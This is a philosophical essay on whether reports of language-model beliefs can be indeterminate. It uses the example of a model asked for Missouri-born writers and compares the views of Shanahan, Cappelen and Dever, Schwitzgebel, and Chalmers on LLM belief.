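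A report can be determinate even if the tests leave more than one possible content. Missouri gained its north-western corner in the late 1830s, after Twain's birth, and perhaps nothing about M settles whether its "born in Missouri" covers the state as it was in 1835 or as it is now. But anyone born inside the old borders was also born inside the present ones, so if we use "Missouri" to mean the present state, "M believes that Twain was born in Missouri" is true on either interpretation.

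## Ways to treat reports that lack a single content

A librarian is planning a display about writers born in Missouri, and she asks a language model, M, for names. M always includes Mark Twain. About half the time it also includes Jonathan Franzen, who was born in Illinois but grew up in Missouri, and it treats similar writers the same way. Its answers to follow-up questions are just as mixed, and it can't name the town where Twain was born. Suppose also that nothing in M's workings or training history favours one account of its beliefs. Two interpretations are then admissible: a narrow one, on which M believes that Twain was born in Missouri, and a broad one, on which M believes only that he was born or grew up there. The report "M believes that Mark Twain was born in Missouri" is true on the narrow interpretation and false on the broad one, so it is indeterminate. The librarian still needs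 some way to describe M to her colleagues.

### Avoiding the word

Someone reporting on a model could stop using the word "believes". In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) urged researchers to be careful with it. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob and a simple question-answering program which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Alice can casually say that both of them knew, much as people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park. But he denied that the program "really" knew. The model inside it predicts likely words, and knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A model can also predict "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", even though the resulting phrase isn't a claim that anyone could know.

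In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explained that he had not meant this as metaphysics. His point was that "belief" isn't always an appropriate word for a model, even where it would suit a person who said the same thing. He gave a sample paraphrase, on which a model's weights predispose it to produce one string of text when prompted with another. The librarian could say:

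M's weights dispose it to answer "yes" to the question "Was Mark Twain born in Missouri?"

This is determinately true, because the two interpretations agree about what M prints. But she can infer very little from it. It doesn't follow that M will put Twain on a list or give the same answer in French. She could never finish adding a sentence for every such prompt, and the belief report was useful because it covered them all at once. Shanahan accepts that loose talk of belief is easier and helps people make sense of a conversation.

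He is more willing to attribute beliefs to systems that do more than talk. He thinks people originally used "belief" for creatures that find things out and then act differently, such as someone who walks over to a pot to check whether it has water in it. A simple chatbot can't do that. A system that can see, search the web or move a robot comes closer, so we need fewer caveats when we say it believes something.

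Shanahan is discussing when to use the word "belief", but the same abilities can also help settle what a belief is about. Suppose M starts checking its lists online before sending them. If it looks up Franzen's birthplace, finds that it was Illinois and removes him, and does the same with similar writers, the broad interpretation no longer fits.

### Taking the report literally

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, see no need to avoid saying that language models have beliefs. When people ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, they can observe that it understands the question and answers it. Cappelen and Dever take reliable answers as evidence of knowledge, and they hold that anything that knows something also believes it. They treat answering questions as evidence of belief, not as all there is to having beliefs. They compare this evidence to finding Jones standing over a corpse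 with a knife, which is a good reason to think he is the murderer even though he could be innocent. They are almost as confident that ChatGPT understands questions as they are that most people do.

They also argue that people mean such reports literally. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry will take it back if asked whether refrigerators get angry, but someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and describe the directions. It would also be strange for "answered" in "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude" to apply literally to Simon but only loosely to Claude.

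The librarian can apply the first of these tests to her own report. If a colleague asks whether M really thinks anything about Twain, she can point to the lists. If he asks whether M thinks that Twain was born in Missouri or only that he came from there, she may well back down, though she would still maintain that M has some belief about Twain and Missouri. So Cappelen and Dever's arguments support her use of the verb, but they don't settle what should follow "that". A report can be literal and still indeterminate, just as "Bob is bald" can be literal when Bob is a borderline case.

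A literalist could try to make the report true by matching M's beliefs to its words. Cappelen and Dever suggest, as a toy model, that ChatGPT believes something because it is inclined to say it. On this model, M would have the narrow belief, because it is inclined to say that Twain was born in Missouri and its words have their English meanings. But then M's beliefs could never differ from what its words mean in English. We don't interpret people that way. The child who misuses "cousin" doesn't believe that her uncle is her aunt's son.

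Cappelen and Dever themselves allow for such differences. They discuss research in which GPT-4 tried to describe what activated individual neurons, or computing units, in the older model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 tentatively associated one neuron with truth, skin or sun. They suggest that this association might reflect an odd but expressible category, or a content that people don't have, though they warn against inferring contents directly from such results. They also accept that what a system means by its text could stop being obvious. A literalist would then need a theory of content to decide what the system believes, as the librarian does with M.

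### Belief as a pattern with gaps

When someone's behaviour is mixed, there may be no hidden belief behind it. Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that what someone believes depends on fairly accessible facts about how they would act, feel and reason. Believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, recoil from them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. The underlying machinery doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter to whether someone is an extravert. Someone with only some of these dispositions is an in-between case.

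Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the pattern, so a system without any would be at best an in-between believer. For AI systems he therefore defines "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour and reasoning. Roughly, a model believes* that P if:

- it consistently says P when asked, and often says it when P is relevant to something else;
- it rarely denies P or claims not to know;
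- it usually draws obvious conclusions from P when they matter;
- all this is fairly stable, unless new evidence against P appears.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It said iron, then listed the elements and concluded in the same reply that it was cobalt. He thought it was probably wrong to say that the model had a belief* about this. But he thought models were stable enough to have a belief* that Paris is the capital of France, and that later models would be unlikely to get the manganese question wrong.

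M meets the first two conditions for the narrow content, since it always says that Twain was born in Missouri. It partly meets the third, because it only sometimes concludes that his mother must have been in Missouri when he was born. It meets all three conditions for the broad content. So M believes* that Twain was born or grew up in Missouri, and is an in-between case of believing* that he was born there.

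The narrow report is then neither plainly true nor plainly false. Schwitzgebel recommends asking whether it is good enough for the purpose at hand. It is good enough if the librarian wants to know whether M will suggest Twain for the display, but misleading if she is relying on M to leave out people who merely grew up in the state. The drawback of this approach is that people pass reports on, and a colleague who reads hers in an email may use it for something she never had in mind.

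### Whether "quasi-belief" avoids the problem

In his work on what users talk to, Chalmers says a system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour makes it interpretable as believing that p, given an appropriate method of interpretation. Interpretationists offer this as an account of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term, which he can apply without deciding whether models have minds. His generalized propositional attitudes serve a similar purpose. Even a thermostat can have them, because it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70.

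Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we could say the same of ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's remarks into questions. ELIZA would quasi-desire to know more about its users, yet the difference between it and a modern model doesn't feel like merely one of degree. Congdon thinks we will eventually have to find out whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief.

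Chalmers can accept that the word "quasi-belief" only postpones this question. Often we don't need to answer it yet. Smith and colleagues give the example of a user who says that Gemini is confused because it thinks a programming project uses one tool when it uses another. The user corrects the prompt and tries again, which is sensible whether Gemini had a belief or a quasi-belief.

But the user in this example knows what Gemini has got wrong. The librarian doesn't know which belief to attribute to M, and calling it a quasi-belief doesn't help her. M is interpretable as believing that Twain was born in Missouri, and equally interpretable as believing only that he was born or grew up there. The truth value of "M quasi-believes that Mark Twain was born in Missouri" depends on what "interpretable" requires:

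- **One appropriate interpretation is enough.** The report is true, but the librarian can't rely on what follows from it, because an equally good interpretation has different consequences.
- **All appropriate interpretations must agree.** The report is false. She can truly say that M doesn't quasi-believe that Twain was born in Missouri, but her colleagues may take this to mean that M has doubts about it.
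- **Only the best interpretation counts.** The method must then have some reason to prefer the narrow interpretation or the broad one, and nothing about M provides one.

So Chalmers's definition sets aside whether M's state is really a belief, but "interpretable as believing that p" still needs one p.

Chalmers considers a related objection, that models are too unstable or too unlike people for us to interpret them this way. He replies that a core of consistency is enough, so a model can have many quasi-beliefs on subjects where its answers are steady, even if it lacks them on subjects where its answers vary.

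This is a good reply to the worry about instability, but steady answers can fit more than one content. M's answers about Twain are completely steady, and they fit both contents. To rule one out, M would also have to answer consistently about people like Franzen, for whom the two contents give different results. A core of consistency is enough for a particular report only if it includes the cases that distinguish p from the other candidate contents.

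A similar difficulty arises in actual models. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares several ways of giving a model information, including showing it past outcomes and telling it a rate. In models with 8 to 12 billion weights, a record of outcomes affected how the model continued the sequence but hardly changed its estimate, whereas giving it the counts from the same record did change the estimate. Suppose the record showed a coin landing heads three times out of four. We might say the model quasi-believed that the coin favoured heads if we went by how it continued the record, but not if we went by its estimate. The definition of quasi-belief doesn't specify which to use.

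Another option is to use generalized attitudes, whose objects don't have to be ordinary propositions. We could then say that M has an attitude to the narrow and broad contents taken together, which would give M a single, though unusual, content. But this would only rename the list of admissible interpretations, and it may be unclear what belongs on that list. For example, a third content that also covered people who went to college in Missouri might fit M almost as well.

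### Asserting only what all interpretations share

The librarian could instead restrict herself to reports that are true on every admissible interpretation. She would then refuse to say that M believes Twain was born in Missouri, and also refuse to say that M doesn't. She could still say:

M believes that Mark Twain was born or grew up in Missouri.

This is determinately true. She can infer that M will suggest Twain for a display about writers with roots in the state, but nothing about whether M will leave Franzen out of the display she is planning.

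The rule is hard to follow because a speaker has to know the rival interpretations. If the librarian has never seen M's answers about Franzen, she has no reason to suspect the broad interpretation, and she will make the stronger report in good faith. If she tries to allow for every possible rival, she can say only that M has some belief about Twain. A more practical rule is to weaken a report only when there is some evidence for a rival.

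Supervaluation also makes it determinately true that M's belief about Twain's origins has either the narrow content or the broad one. This is slightly odd, because it sounds as if there were a hidden fact about which content the belief has. Schwitzgebel can simply describe the mixed pattern. But supervaluation gives clear rules for reasoning, which calling the belief "in-between" doesn't provide. Anyone born in Missouri was born or grew up there, so on each interpretation where M has the narrow belief, it also has the broad one. The librarian can rely on that conditional even though she can't assert that M has the narrow belief.

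### Contents as readings on a scale

A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is more correct than the other. Donald Davidson made a similar comparison in 1974 when discussing belief and meaning. He observed that if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well, because the gaps within each set are equal. Perhaps a belief report matches a sentence to M's state as a thermometer reading matches a number to a room's temperature, and different sentences can record the same facts.

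Celsius converts to Fahrenheit by F = 1.8C + 32, so 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The steps are equal on both scales, so the even spacing is a fact about the temperatures. But 20 is twice 10 and 68 isn't twice 50, so "twice as hot" describes the numbers on one scale, not the heat.

We can treat the narrow and broad interpretations as two scales for M:

| What M does | Narrow interpretation | Broad interpretation |
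|---|---|---|
| always lists Twain | believes that he was born in Missouri | believes that he was born or grew up there |
| sometimes lists Franzen | applies its category wrongly | applies its category correctly |
| sometimes omits Franzen | applies its category correctly | applies its category wrongly |

Both interpretations fit the same lists, but they differ on which of M's answers are mistakes. The report about Twain is true on the narrow scale and false on the broad one. The librarian can use either scale as long as she doesn't mix them.

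One drawback is that English has no equivalent of "degrees Celsius" for belief reports, so her colleagues won't know which scale she is using unless she explains it. Another is that more seems to depend on the choice than with temperature. When M outputs the claim that Franzen was born in Missouri, it has made a mistake about him on the narrow interpretation, but on the broad one it may believe something true and express it badly. Davidson would say that if all the evidence fits both descriptions, there is no real difference between them.

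I find that easier to accept for Franzen than for some of the other cases. In the trade-off argument, the same choices fitted both 80 per cent and 20 per cent confidence that Twain was born in Missouri. Someone who treats these as two scales for the same state must say there is no real difference between M thinking this likely and thinking it unlikely. More plausibly, one of the descriptions leaves out something about M's evidence.

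### People are hard to pin down too

If a neighbour tells you that Twain was from Missouri, you might report that she believes he was born there. But she may never have distinguished being born in a state from growing up there, and perhaps nothing about her settles which she meant. The report is still useful if you only want to know where she would send a tourist who likes Twain. We can usually ignore such indeterminacy in people because our purposes seldom depend on it. Smith and colleagues don't conclude from the case of the forgotten keycard that beliefs are meaningless. Schwitzgebel points out that people are also inconsistent and reason badly, so we shouldn't hold models to too high a standard.

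According to Smith and colleagues, models' beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals and depend much more on context. A chat model also takes few actions that we can check its words against. We should therefore expect reports of models' beliefs to be indeterminate more often than reports of people's beliefs, especially when they draw fine distinctions. We have less reason to expect this when the reports concern simple, widely known facts.

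Models can also hold a prediction on very little evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* distinguishes a belief's content (the prediction it now yields) from its weight (how many new observations that prediction counts for). Researchers changed models' activations to produce the prediction that a record of outcomes would have produced. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new observations undid the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In a model with a different design, the change persisted. People can also hold opinions on little evidence, but nobody can give a person an opinion by adjusting her brain instead of showing her evidence.

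Other differences between M and a person are in kind. We assume that a neighbour's categories are much like ours because she has a similar body and learned her words among people who shared her surroundings. Shanahan argues that our expectations of each other rest on this common background, and that we lack it with language models. M's training text makes it likely that its categories match ours, but we have to test this more carefully for M than for the neighbour. It is also usually clear whose belief we are reporting when the subject is a person, whereas M's weights are used in thousands of separate conversations at once.

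Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can return a model to an earlier state and continue from it in many different ways, which *Same Answer, Different Future* describes as forking futures. They could ask M about Twain's mother, then go back to the same state and ask about Franzen, without the first question affecting the second answer. If you ask your neighbour whether she meant that Twain was born in Missouri or only grew up there, you may cause her to draw the distinction for the first time, and you can't go back and ask her something else instead. Researchers can therefore explore far more of the answers M would have given. If those answers still fit both interpretations equally well, it becomes more likely that M's belief is indeterminate, rather than that researchers just haven't asked the right question.
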